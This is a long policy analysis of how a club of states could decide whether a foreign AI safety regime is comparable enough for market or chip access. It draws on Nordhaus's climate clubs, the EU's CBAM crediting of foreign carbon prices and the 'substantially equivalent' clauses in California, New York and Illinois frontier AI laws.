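# Judging whether a foreign AI safety regime is comparable enough for club access

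## What a club must judge before it admits a foreign AI regime

An AI safety club would be a group of states that shares a benefit and withholds it from states that do not meet the group's safety conditions. The benefit might be access to the members' markets or a supply of the advanced chips needed to train AI models. Most proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which several US state laws define by training computation (more than 10^26 operations). Before admitting a country, the club would have to examine its regime, meaning everything that constrains AI developers there: laws, regulators, enforcement, and the commitments firms actually keep. A comparability finding is a formal decision that the foreign regime, or a foreign firm's practice, meets the club's standard. Aviation and financial regulators have made similar decisions for decades.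 No AI club appears to be operating as of December 2026, so nobody has had to make a finding on AI safety that determined market access.

### The problem a club is meant to solve

Regulatory arbitrage means choosing a jurisdiction for its lighter rules. In the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala compares it to merchants docking a few miles down the coast to avoid a king's tax. Suppose country A requires outside experts to stress-test every frontier model before release, and country B requires nothing. A developer in A finds the tests slow and expensive, so it moves its work to B, releases the model there, and sells access over the internet to customers everywhere, including in A. Country A loses the developer but still faces the model's risks. Marwala's own version of this case is also hypothetical and names no company that has moved for this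 reason.

Country A can apply its testing rule to anything sold within its borders, but the rule does much less to prevent someone in a third country from launching a cyberattack with the untested model. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that national regulation may fail to manage the risks even inside the country that adopts it, because AI products, misuse and accidents all cross borders. They added that states have geopolitical reasons to regulate too little, and they left open how to induce such states to take part in an international regime.

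A club offers an inducement, and it also somewhat eases the patchwork that developers face when countries each write strict but different rules. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, describes a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation and expects it to lead countries with similar interests to push for harmonization. But Lancieri also expects high stakes and differing interests to create strong obstacles, which could drive countries towards isolation instead.

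### Nordhaus's climate club

The best-known model of such a club comes from climate economics. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, started from the problem of free-riding. A country bears the whole cost of cutting its emissions, while most of the benefit goes to other countries. In the simplest version of the model, a country that considers only its own welfare sets a carbon price of θγ, where θ is its share of world output and γ is the worldwide damage from one more ton of carbon dioxide. If the damage is $25 a ton, a country with a tenth of world output sets a price of $2.50. Given the actual sizes of national economies, Nordhaus estimated that the average price would be about 12 percent of the efficient one.

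In the model, treaties without penalties barely improve on this. As a coalition grows, its members agree on a higher price, and each gains more by leaving while still benefiting from the others' efforts. When countries are identical, the only stable coalitions have two or three members.

Nordhaus's remedy was a group of countries that agree on a minimum carbon price, say $25 a ton, and penalize imports from non-members. The article compares two penalties. A carbon duty charges each import according to its carbon content, so the duty on a ton of steel is higher if it comes from a dirty mill than from a clean one. The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), which charges for the emissions embedded in certain imports, works this way. A uniform tariff charges the same percentage, perhaps 2 percent, on everything non-members sell to the club.

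Nordhaus preferred the flat tariff because a carbon duty is complicated to design and misses emissions from goods that are not traded. The United States exports less than 1 percent of its electricity, for example, so a duty would barely affect emissions from American coal plants. The flat tariff is the same for every product and requires only a yes-or-no test of membership. In simulations with 15 regions, a fairly low tariff produced high participation as long as the target carbon price did not exceed about $50 a ton.

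The yes-or-no test is easy to apply, though, only because it rests on a measurable carbon price. Somebody still has to establish that a country's policies produce a price of $25 a ton before the country counts as a member. AI safety has no comparable unit, so an AI club that copied the flat tariff would still face the whole problem of measurement, and would have to resolve it when deciding whether to admit a country.

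In the climate case, the penalty for staying outside the club roughly matches the harm an outsider does, but there is no reason to expect this with AI. Nordhaus calculated that a United States outside the club would do about $16 billion a year of extra climate damage to others and, under a 2 percent tariff, lose about $10 billion. These figures are of the same order because big economies tend to be both big emitters and big traders. With AI, a country with little trade could host a developer whose model does harm everywhere, while a large exporter with no frontier developer would pay a heavy penalty for adding almost no risk.

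Nordhaus's tariff benefits the countries that levy it, which is a large part of why they would keep levying it, but an AI club that shuts out a good foreign model deprives its own firms of that model. And if the developer has published the model's weights (its trained parameters), anyone can download and run it, so a border measure may do little to keep it out.

### What to measure, about whom, and by whom

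An AI club has no equivalent of a carbon price to compare, so it has to decide what to measure, whether to measure countries, developers or individual models, and who will do the measuring. The AI counterpart of Nordhaus's carbon duty would be a check on each model or developer that wants to sell to club members, while the counterpart of his flat tariff would be a single judgment on a whole country. The obvious candidates to do the measuring all have a stake in the result, since club members may want to keep a competitor out and the applicant wants to get in.

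Five kinds of evidence could stand in for the missing price:

- The text of foreign laws shows what a state has told developers to do, though a match in wording may be mere paper equivalence, with regulators and firms behaving quite differently.
- Governance indices convert a country's AI policies and institutions into a score, and so make ranking easy.
- Enforcement records show whether a regulator has ever inspected, fined or stopped anybody.
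- Company practice is what developers actually do about severe risks, including whether they follow their safety frameworks, the published documents in which they promise to assess and reduce those risks.
- Test results come from evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold.

### Three meanings of "comparable"

The evidence is of little use until the club has said what it means by "comparable". The word may refer to any of three standards: identical rules, equivalent outcomes or comparable effort.

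A club whose own law requires an independent test before a frontier model goes on sale could judge a foreign regime by one of three standards. A standard of identical rules would require the foreign law to include the same test. A standard of equivalent outcomes would allow other means, such as strict liability and insurers who insist on audits, provided that the foreign developers' models are about as safe as the club's. A standard of comparable effort would measure stringency, meaning how much the regime requires firms to do beyond what they would have done anyway.

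A regime can meet one standard and fail another. A country with no frontier developer could copy the club's statute word for word. Its rules would be identical to the club's, but it would have made no effort, because the statute would constrain nobody. In a second country, the only developer might test its models carefully although no law requires it. The outcome would be good, but the state would have contributed nothing to it. A third country might make a great effort, imposing heavy duties on a reckless developer, and still get only mediocre safety.

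A carbon-pricing club mostly avoids this choice. Nordhaus would let members reach the target price through a tax, tradable permits or a mixture, so the club would not require identical rules. The price is a result that outsiders can observe, and it is also a fair measure of how much pressure a policy puts on a producer at the margin, although equal prices can produce unequal cuts in emissions. An AI club has no single measure that serves both purposes.

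The right standard depends on the club's purpose. If members fear dangerous models reaching their own users and infrastructure, they should judge outcomes, and it hardly matters whether foreign developers are careful because of the law or out of habit. If members fear losing developers to laxer countries, effort is the better standard, because firms are drawn to those countries by the burden they would escape. Identical rules address neither fear directly, but they are appealing because a lawyer can check them by reading documents.

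A club that uses an effort standard must decide how much to expect from states with little capacity. Nordhaus would have excused poor countries from the climate club until they reached middle income. States that cannot staff a testing institute could reasonably ask an AI club for similar treatment, but exempting them would not make their models any safer.

### Proposals and laws in late 2026

Several authors have proposed tying market access to verified safety. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) propose that democracies form a coalition that admits sellers to the world's largest markets only if they meet verifiable safety standards. The coalition would enact "digital border measures" against uncertified agentic services, which are AI services that plan and act with some independence. To keep compliance costs low, sellers would supply cryptographic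 receipts, consisting of proof of which model version produced an output and audit logs that nobody can alter afterwards. The proposal takes up a few paragraphs of a very long paper and doesn't define the safety standard. A receipt can show that a seller ran the certified version of a model, but it is harder to judge whether the certification is good evidence of safety.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a different benefit for members. A coalition of democracies would share chips and chipmaking equipment among its members and deny them to adversaries. It would also coordinate rules like those he recommends for the United States. Under those rules, qualified third parties would test models above a compute threshold for four dangers (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other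 three), and the government could block a model that failed. Countries less naturally aligned with the founders could join if they were prepared to meet the coalition's standards. Those standards include rejecting AI-powered repression as well as testing models, so a country with excellent safety oversight might still fail. Amodei, whose company these rules would govern, does not say how the coalition would determine whether an applicant met its standards.

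In *Domestic frontier AI regulation an IAEA for AI an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) also proposes using chips as leverage, by barring advanced-chip imports by any state whose frontier regulation an international agency has not certified. Marwala's article for the United Nations University proposes instead that developers carry "governance passports", auditable records of how they trained, tested and monitored their models, as a condition of market access, while governments work towards recognizing one another's core safety standards.

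Existing rules are mostly ordinary laws that apply to anyone who sells in a market. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that the EU's AI Act keeps non-compliant systems off the European market. California, New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging baseline across state and international rules, under which developers must write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess their models for dangerous capabilities, and take measures against catastrophic outcomes. These laws regulate sellers directly and do not make access depend on a finding about the regime in the seller's home country, which a club that judged countries would need to do.

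Governments have also begun to bargain over access, though on grounds other than safety. At the G7 summit in June 2026, leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* describes the formula as a compromise between American restrictions and European pressure. Both articles focus on alliances and cyber defence. In November the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on AI supply chains under an initiative named Pax Silica. The declaration provides for five working groups and no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*.

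Two international statements from the autumn of 2026 concern safety, but neither sets a condition for access. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published in September, calls for mandatory testing before release and common standards. It also asks UN members to explore an institution able to verify compliance. In *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the European Commission and leaders and ministers from 21 countries had signed, but the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not.

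The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), as published on Government.nl, goes further on measurement. Its signatories agree to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standardized format, so that others can compare them. Nine governments, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, signed it in November, as did nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States and China again did not sign. A club would therefore have an American commitment to examine here only if it judged developers and not just countries.

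## The carbon price as a benchmark, and what the EU refuses to credit

The EU's carbon border charge, CBAM, involves the closest existing equivalent to the comparison an AI club would have to make. It applies to steel, cement, aluminium, fertilizer and a few other goods. The EU wants the charge to match what its own producers pay under its emissions trading system (ETS), which requires a plant to hold an allowance for every tonne it emits. But a foreign steelmaker may already have paid for its carbon at home, and would then pay twice. The EU therefore deducts the foreign payment, so it has to decide which foreign policies count as payments and how much to deduct for each.

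The European Commission set out the rules for this deduction in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2498, published on 16 November 2026. On 1 December the Council of the EU announced a provisional deal with the European Parliament to strengthen CBAM (*Carbon border adjustment mechanism*, 2026).

### How the EU credits a foreign carbon price

The calculation starts with embedded emissions, the greenhouse gases released in making the imported goods and their relevant precursors (the pig iron that goes into steel, for example). An importer can use actual data from the plant or fall back on the Commission's published default values. If making each tonne of steel releases two tonnes of carbon dioxide, a 50-tonne shipment has embedded emissions of 100 tonnes.

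According to *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM* (Haas, 2026), importers may claim deductions for carbon taxes, levies and fees in the producer's home country, and for payments under mandatory emissions trading or baseline-and-credit systems. Baseline-and-credit systems set each plant a target, often in emissions per tonne of product. Plants that beat the target earn credits, and plants that miss it must buy them. The mechanism must be binding on producers and cover goods sold at home as well as exports. Without the second condition, a government could charge for carbon only on shipments to Europe, collecting money that would otherwise have gone to the EU without charging the rest of its industry.

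Taşkın (2026) reports in *Türkiye'nin emisyon ticaret sistemi AB'nin karbon tüzüğünde yer aldı* that the recognized systems appear in an annex to the regulation. Haas mentions those of Turkey, China, India, South Korea and the United Kingdom, among others.

Being on the list does little by itself, because the EU credits only the effective carbon price, which is what the producer paid per tonne after free allowances, exemptions, reduced tax rates, refunds and other compensation. This matters a great deal for China, whose carbon market gives industrial plants most of their allowances free. Caixin's *中国碳市场获欧盟“碳关税”认可 但免费配额不计入抵扣* (2026) explains that only the money Chinese firms spend on allowances can be counted.

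The plant's operator then has to prove the payment by filling in the Commission's electronic template and attaching emissions verification documents, payment records, allowance transactions and details of any rebates. An independent certifier checks whether the plant paid and whether the sums are right, and must reach "reasonable assurance", an auditor's term for high but not absolute confidence.

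Importers who lack such a certificate can use a default carbon price published by the Commission. If they also used default values for the embedded emissions, the default price is their only option. Importers with actual emissions data can choose between the certified price and the default, which makes gaming possible. They will presumably use the default if the plant paid less than the default for its country, and get a certificate if the plant paid more. The cost to the EU depends on how cautiously the Commission sets the defaults.

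Finally, the foreign payment reduces the number of certificates an importer must surrender to settle its CBAM bill. Each certificate covers one tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. The reduction equals the foreign payment, converted into euros at the Commission's annual exchange rate, divided by the year's average certificate price.

### A worked deduction

Mondaq's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism CBAM first release of CBAM certificate price* gives a certificate price of €75.36 for the first quarter of 2026, used here as the annual average. Two hypothetical plants each export goods with 100 tonnes of embedded emissions. Plant A's country has a carbon market with a nominal price of €10 a tonne but gives out 80 percent of allowances free. Plant B's country has no carbon price, but the plant spends €40 per tonne emitted to meet an emissions standard there.

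Plant A needs 100 allowances and gets 80 of them free, so it buys 20 for €200. Its effective carbon price is €2 a tonne, a fifth of the nominal one. Dividing €200 by the certificate price of €75.36 gives a deduction of about 2.65 certificates.

| | Plant A (carbon market) | Plant B (emissions standard) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at home | €200 | €4,000 |
| Deduction | 2.65 certificates | None |
| Certificates owed | 97.35 | 100 |
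| Cost of certificates | €7,336 | €7,536 |
| Total cost | €7,536 | €11,536 |

Plant B spent twenty times as much as Plant A on climate policy and got nothing for it. Plant A's total is the same as if its country had no carbon price at all, since every euro it pays at home comes off the bill at the border. (The totals ignore who actually bears the cost; in practice the importer pays for the certificates and may or may not push the cost back onto the plant.)

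The example leaves out one large adjustment. European producers still receive free allowances, so the EU reduces the number of certificates importers owe to match. *CBAM certificates and price*, on Luxembourg's environment portal, describes a gradual phase-out of this adjustment by 2034. Until then, actual bills will be smaller than those in the table, and much smaller in the first years.

"The carbon price" can mean two different numbers, even when both are in euros per tonne. If Plant A cuts its emissions by one tonne and keeps its 80 free allowances, it saves €10. Its marginal incentive to cut is therefore €10 per tonne, although its average cost is only €2 per tonne. An economist measuring how strongly the policy encourages the plant to change would use the marginal figure. The EU uses the average because it is trying to equalize costs between foreign and European producers. The right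 number depends on the purpose of the scheme, as does the choice between effort and outcome in the AI case.

### Why standards and subsidies earn nothing

The EU gives no credit for a performance standard that puts no price on emissions, or for a subsidy for clean production. India's carbon market gives plants targets for emissions per tonne of product and lets them trade credits. A plant that misses its target can claim the cost of the credits it buys, but one that spends heavily to meet its target exactly can claim nothing, because it has bought no credits. If India kept the targets but ended the trading, no plant could claim anything.

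The EU defends this refusal partly on grounds of equal treatment. A European steelmaker also has to obey pollution permits and energy-efficiency rules, and it gets no discount on its ETS allowances for doing so. If the EU credited the cost of foreign standards, foreign plants would get a deduction that their European competitors do not.

A better argument, and I think most economists would agree, is that CBAM already rewards a standard that works, because it charges for embedded emissions. Suppose Plant B would have emitted 150 tonnes without the standard. Cutting that to 100 saved its importer 50 certificates, worth €3,768, which is nearly what the plant spent. But this holds only if the importer uses actual data, because a default value is the same for a clean plant and a dirty one. And because the saving depends on tonnes cut rather than money spent, an expensive standard that cuts few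 emissions gets little reward.

Another reason is that the cost of meeting a standard is harder to verify than an allowance purchase. A certifier can check the purchase against a bank record and a registry. For a standard, the certifier would have to work out which parts of a new furnace the plant bought to comply and which it would have bought anyway.

The refusal also puts pressure on other governments to price carbon, since a government that does so keeps revenue that would otherwise go to the EU. In its review of CBAM, the European Commission counted about 80 carbon pricing instruments in 95 jurisdictions, covering about 28 percent of global emissions in 2025. Carbon Market Watch's feedback on the draft rules, *Carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM)* (2026), credits CBAM with increasing demand for carbon pricing but leaves open whether it makes policy abroad stricter. In the table,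 Plant A's total cost stays the same whatever it pays at home (up to the EU price), so its government can raise the carbon price on exports to Europe at no cost to the exporters. But the price also has to apply to goods sold at home, where nobody refunds it, so CBAM may not lead to stricter policy unless the government is willing to burden its domestic industry.

India has objected that CBAM ignores the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" in the UN climate treaties, under which rich countries with large past emissions should do more than poor ones. Putting India's carbon market on the list does not answer the objection, because an Indian plant still owes the difference between a low Indian price and a European price that was not designed for a country at India's income level.

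The American complaint is closer to Plant B's. The United States has no federal carbon price and has relied on regulations, tax credits and public investment, which earn no credit under CBAM. The Commission promised in a joint statement with Washington in August 2025 to work on extra flexibility in how CBAM applies, after the US raised concerns about its smaller firms. This concession concerns administration and doesn't change the rule on non-price policies.

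Trade lawyers also object that a rule recognizing only one type of climate policy looks vulnerable under World Trade Organization (WTO) case law. In 1998 the WTO's appeals body faulted the United States for banning shrimp from countries that had not adopted essentially the American programme for keeping turtles out of nets. Three years later it accepted a revised version that required programmes "comparable in effectiveness". The EU can reply that CBAM bans nothing and that a country with clean production pays little whatever its policies. No WTO panel has yet settled the question.

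### Three ways to call climate policies equivalent

These disputes involve three different ideas of equivalence. CBAM credits only a carbon price paid abroad against its own charge. This is easy to verify and hard to fake, but it treats a country with strict regulation and no carbon price as if it had done nothing. The second approach converts other policies into an equivalent price, and the third ignores policies and measures the carbon in the goods.

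One policy can have several carbon price equivalents, although conversion sounds fair and economists have put a lot of work into it. Suppose Plant B's standard cut its emissions from 140 tonnes to 100 at a cost of €4,000. Dividing the cost by the 100 tonnes still emitted gives €40 per tonne, while dividing it by the 40 tonnes avoided gives €100. The carbon price that would have led the plant to make the same cut might be €60, if cheaper methods than the prescribed one were available.

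The problem gets worse if the starting point is uncertain. Perhaps the plant was about to replace an old furnace, and its emissions would have fallen to 110 tonnes without the standard. The standard then avoided only 10 tonnes, at €400 each. By this measure, a policy looks stricter the less it achieves for its money, and a standard that achieved nothing would have an infinite price.

The OECD has tried more than one of these methods. Its *Effective Carbon Prices* (2013), which uses the phrase differently from the EU, estimated the cost to society of each tonne of emissions avoided under policies in 15 countries. Taxes and trading systems generally avoided emissions far more cheaply than subsidies did, so subsidies had higher "prices". These estimates can help a finance ministry find savings, but they are a poor basis for a border credit because they would give more credit to wasteful policies.

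The OECD's later series on effective carbon rates adds up carbon taxes, allowance prices and excise duties on fuel. These charges are set by law or in a market, so no one has to estimate what would have happened without them. But the series leaves out standards, which were the reason for wanting a conversion. Economists at the International Monetary Fund have instead modelled the carbon price that would cut emissions by as much as a given policy. Their method covers nearly every policy, but the results depend on the model.

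The economists Joseph Aldy and William Pizer argued in 2016 that a good measure of a country's climate effort should be comprehensive, rest on data that others can measure and replicate, and be available for every country. No measure they examined did well on all three criteria. Emissions are fairly easy to observe but are a poor measure of effort, since they also fall in a recession. Carbon prices are observable too but leave out other policies. The cost of cutting emissions is the closest measure of effort, but estimating it requires modeling what the country would have emitted otherwise. Aldy and Pizer recommended using several measures together.

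Aldy, Pizer and colleagues used four models to assess the pledges countries made under the Paris climate agreement, and found that the cost of the last tonne cut varied between countries by two orders of magnitude. Across that wide a range, even a crude model can probably separate the top from the bottom. A border charge needs much more precision, because exporters from countries in the middle will dispute even small differences in what they owe.

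Several bills in the US Congress take the third approach and compare carbon intensity, the emissions released per tonne of product. The Clean Competition Act, introduced by Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, would charge American and foreign producers for emissions above a baseline set at the American industry average. The Foreign Pollution Fee Act, from Senators Bill Cassidy and Lindsey Graham, would charge imports that are more carbon-intensive than the American equivalent, but not American producers. Neither bill requires anyone to judge a foreign law, because the charge depends on carbon intensity, regardless of whether a plant is clean because of a tax, a standard or hydropower.

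Giving credit for hydropower also has a drawback. A smelter in a country with plenty of it scores well even if the government has no climate policy, while one in a coal-dependent country that has just made painful reforms scores badly. Because intensity measures outcomes, it will often reward the wrong governments if the aim is to reward effort. Using the American average as the baseline also suits American industry, which is relatively clean in steel.

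### What makes a price usable

The EU can credit a foreign carbon price because the price has four properties:

- It comes in one unit, euros per tonne, whatever the policy behind it.
- It is additive, so a €5 tax and €3 spent on allowances for the same tonne make €8, and free allowances and rebates can simply come off the total.
- Payment records prove it, and the person checking them needs no opinion about climate policy.
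- It attaches to a product, so the EU can work out how much carbon cost went into a particular shipment of steel.

Foreign schemes do not always cover the same gases or the same parts of a factory as the EU's. Fastmarkets' *EU draft lays down rules on how prices paid abroad affect CBAM* reports that the May draft of the rules would have tolerated a mismatch of up to 5 percent. A government could also charge a steelmaker €30 a tonne and return most of it through cheap electricity or a research grant, and the certifier would have to notice that this was compensation.

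Still, the four properties together let the EU recognize China's carbon market without deciding whether China's climate policy is good enough. An AI club would find a similar ability very useful. For the EU, recognition is only the first step. The second is a deduction based on how much Chinese plants paid, so a weak scheme gets a small credit. An AI club that grants or refuses market access has no second step to correct for a weak regime, so it must judge the regime's quality when it decides whether to recognize it. The club could offer partial access, for example by keeping a doubtful developer's models out of hospitals and power grids, but it would still need some way of ranking regimes.

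The EU's calculation also multiplies the carbon price by a quantity, tonnes of carbon dioxide. It makes sense to treat tonnes from different countries alike because a tonne does the same damage to the climate wherever it comes from. AI has no such quantity. Training computation is measurable, but two models trained with the same amount of it can differ greatly in what they can do and in how well their developers have secured them.

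### Compliance spending

The most obvious substitute is what developers spend on safety. Money for outside testers and money for security staff can be added into one total, and accountants could check much of it. But it is, in effect, the €40 a tonne that Plant B spent, so an AI club that relied on it would be crediting the same kind of spending that the EU refuses to credit.

The refusal looks even wiser for AI, because it is so hard to say what counts as safety spending. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell. Protecting a model's weights from theft protects the public and the developer's investment. A developer could report all of this as safety spending, or none of it, without falsifying its accounts. Stringency is harder still to isolate, because only the developer knows what it would have spent without the regime.

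Spending also measures inputs. Suppose one developer pays $50 million for a large team of outside testers, and another finds the same flaws with $5 million of automated testing. The first would score ten times as high without being any safer. Under CBAM, an inexpensive measure that works still counts, because it lowers a product's embedded emissions. AI safety has no equivalent metric. Spending is also hard to assign to a single product, because a developer may use the same research and security team for a dozen models.

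A very low figure might still be useful to the club. If a regime requires extensive testing before release and a developer has spent almost nothing on testing, an inspector should ask how the developer complied. A high figure is much weaker evidence, because it is easy to produce.

### Liability insurance premiums

Insurance looks more promising, since a premium is a price. If the law made developers pay for the harm their models cause and required them to insure against it, insurers would have a reason to examine the models and charge more to cover dangerous ones. The developer would have a record of its payments, and the insurer, unlike most regulators, would lose money if it judged badly.

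But a premium covers only what the insurer might have to pay. It is roughly (1 + *k*) × E[min(*L*, *C*)], where *L* is the loss, *C* is the most the policy will pay out, E is the average over all possible outcomes, and *k* is the insurer's margin for costs, profit and uncertainty. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, the expected damage is $100 million a year. If the policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer's expected payout is $1 million, and with a 50 percent margin the premium is $1.5 million. The premium would be the same if the possible damage were $1 trillion. It therefore leaves out almost all the damage from the disasters a club would most want to prevent.

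A club also couldn't interpret a premium without knowing why it was high or low. A low premium might mean that the model is safe, or that courts in the developer's country seldom award damages. A high one might mean that the model is dangerous, which should count against the applicant, or that the country has a strict liability law, which should count in its favour. A state that wanted its developers admitted could also have a public insurer charge whatever premium the club wanted to see.

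A club could remove some of this ambiguity by writing the insurance policy itself. Every developer seeking access would buy the same cover, under the same liability rules and with the same payout limit, from an insurer the club had approved. Premiums would then be comparable, and they could help show the risk of frequent, moderate harms such as fraud or faulty medical advice, where insurers can learn from claims. But this would mostly compare developers, because the home country's regime would affect premiums only as far as insurers believed it made developers safer. The problem of the largest losses would also remain.

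### Expected harm

The club could instead try to estimate expected harm, which is what it cares about. It would multiply the probability of each kind of damage a model could do by the size of that damage, then add the results. In principle this gives one unit, dollars or lives, and includes the catastrophes that insurance leaves out. Like embedded emissions, this measure would also give regimes credit for results, however they achieved them.

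Unlike a carbon price, expected harm leaves no record of payments to check. The probabilities have to come from risk models and expert judgment, and there is almost no experience of the worst events to test them against. By a standard rule of thumb, *n* trials without an accident give 95 percent confidence only that the chance of an accident per trial is below about 3/*n*. If twenty frontier models each ran for a year without a catastrophe, the yearly chance for each could be put only below about 15 percent at that confidence level. Getting it below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 accident-free years of operation, and even that assumes that all the models carry the same risk and that their risks are independent. Next year's models will also be more capable than this year's, so the record will always come from less capable models than the ones being assessed.

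The harms from different AI models also can't be added together, as those from carbon emissions can. A tonne of carbon dioxide from one steel mill does harm whether or not the mill next door emits one. But if two models can each help an amateur make the same pathogen, withdrawing one achieves little while the other is on sale, so the harm attributable to the pair is not the sum of two separate harms. That harm also depends on things neither developer controls, such as how closely DNA suppliers screen their orders.

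An applicant could therefore submit a careful estimate of one chance in ten thousand, and a rival could answer with one in a hundred. The club would have no payment record or accident history to show which was right. It might still want both estimates, because its inspectors could use the assumptions behind them to decide what to check. But the hundredfold gap between the estimates could easily be larger than any difference between the two countries' regimes.

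## Comparing the text of AI laws

The text of a foreign regime's laws is the easiest evidence to gather about it. Lawyers can compare two statutes duty by duty and mark the gaps without estimating any probabilities. CSIS did this in 2026 for nine frameworks that deal with frontier AI.

Six of the nine are American state bills, three of which are now law: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Michigan's HB 4668 and Massachusetts's S. 2630 were still before their legislatures in June, when the analysis ends, and California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. The other three frameworks are the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which developers of general-purpose models can sign as a way of complying with the EU AI Act; the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which leading AI companies made voluntarily in May 2024; and a transparency framework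 that Anthropic proposed to legislators.

### What the nine frameworks share

All nine texts share the four baseline duties described above, including writing a safety framework and taking measures against catastrophe. They agree less on other provisions. For example, RAISE and the Seoul commitments have no whistleblower protections, and deadlines for reporting an incident range from 24 hours to 15 days.

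A club could therefore quickly establish that California and Illinois impose the same four duties, but it would learn much less about how strict those duties are. CSIS found that burdensome bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. In SB 53's preamble, California's legislators acknowledged that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as a best practice. Such a law can match the club's own word for word without changing anything firms do this year. It may matter later, when a firm wants to drop its framework and faces a penalty for doing so. But California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any firm large enough to be subject to the duty.

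The nine frameworks are also not independent of one another, because the same companies, academics and campaign groups advised on most of them. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher, backed SB 1047 and then chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation for the EU's code. When two texts agree because the same people helped with both, this is weak evidence that two governments separately reached the same judgment about what safety requires.

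The duties are also mostly procedural. Each of the three enacted laws requires large developers to describe how they set risk thresholds and then follow their own description. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 describes this as a duty "to explain whether and how they assess, mitigate, and manage catastrophic risks". A developer could comply with thresholds so low that they delay half its models, or so high that no model ever reaches them. An earlier version of RAISE would have barred developers from releasing high-risk models, but legislators removed that ban.

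### Same duties, different models and harms

The frameworks differ more in scope than in duties, and CSIS groups the differences under four headings:

- Who bears the duties. RAISE and SB 53 bind only developers. SB 315 also binds the outside auditors, and SB 1047 would have reached companies that rent out computing power.
- Which models count. The American bills mostly use a high threshold of training computation, often combined with a test of cost or revenue. The EU's threshold is lower, and its AI Office can also designate smaller models.
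- Which risks count. All the state bills cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control, and most add loss of control over the model. The EU's code adds risks to society such as large-scale manipulation.
- How bad the harm must be. The three enacted state laws start at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The EU also counts disrupted infrastructure, violated rights and environmental damage.

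The threshold for models shows how much this can matter. The EU AI Act's heaviest duties begin at 10^25 operations of training computation. The three state laws begin at 10^26, and most of their duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Three hypothetical developers would fare as follows:

| Training computation | Developer's revenue | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
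|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 | $2 billion | Heaviest duties | None |
| 2 × 10^26 | $300 million | Heaviest duties | Basic transparency report, incident reports, whistleblower rules |
| 2 × 10^26 | $2 billion | Heaviest duties | All duties, including a safety framework |

Using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models trained with more than 10^26 operations as of May 2026, and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. On those figures, the EU's heaviest duties would apply to about six times as many models as the American laws. The true number above 10^26 is probably larger, since Epoch can count only models whose training compute it can estimate, and none of the three comes from Anthropic or Google. A club's lawyers could easily find the threshold in a law's text, but they would need a developer's own records to know which of its models cross it.

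The definitions of harm differ in a less obvious way. Under all three state laws, a cyberattack counts as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal gang used a model to break into a hospital network and directed it at every step, the attack would fall outside that part of the definition, however many patients died. The EU's code has no such limit and covers models that help people carry out large-scale attacks. A comparison by duty would still treat the two regimes as matching, since both require developers to assess their models for cyber risk.

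### "Substantially equivalent" in three American statutes

Three American statutes let developers meet state AI requirements by following suitable federal ones, so legislators have had to define when one AI rule is as good as another. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents whose requirements for reporting critical safety incidents are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than," California's. Each must also be "intended to assess, detect, or mitigate the catastrophic risk".

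The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the reporting section of the RAISE Act, repeats this test almost word for word. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) starts from the same wording but goes further.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designates | Office of Emergency Services | The state's AI oversight office | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, after consulting the attorney general |
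| Operative words | "may adopt regulations designating" | "may adopt regulations designating" | "shall designate on its website" |
| What the federal rule must match | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, the handling of catastrophic risk, and independent audits |
| State duties it can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, but the state gets copies of the reports | The whole Act, to the extent that the developer meets the federal rule |

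In each state, a developer that wants to use the federal route must declare this to the agency. From then on, meeting the federal rule counts as meeting the state one, and breaking the federal rule violates state law. Guidance is not normally binding, but if a state designated a federal guidance document and a developer opted in, the state's attorney general could sue the developer for ignoring it.

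Neither California nor Illinois defines "substantially equivalent", and the same federal rule could meet that standard in one state but not in another. California allows developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. All three shorten this to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A federal rule with a ten-day deadline would be stricter than California's and much laxer than New York's. A four-day deadline would be harder for New York officials to judge, and the statute contains no guidance on whether one extra day is substantial.

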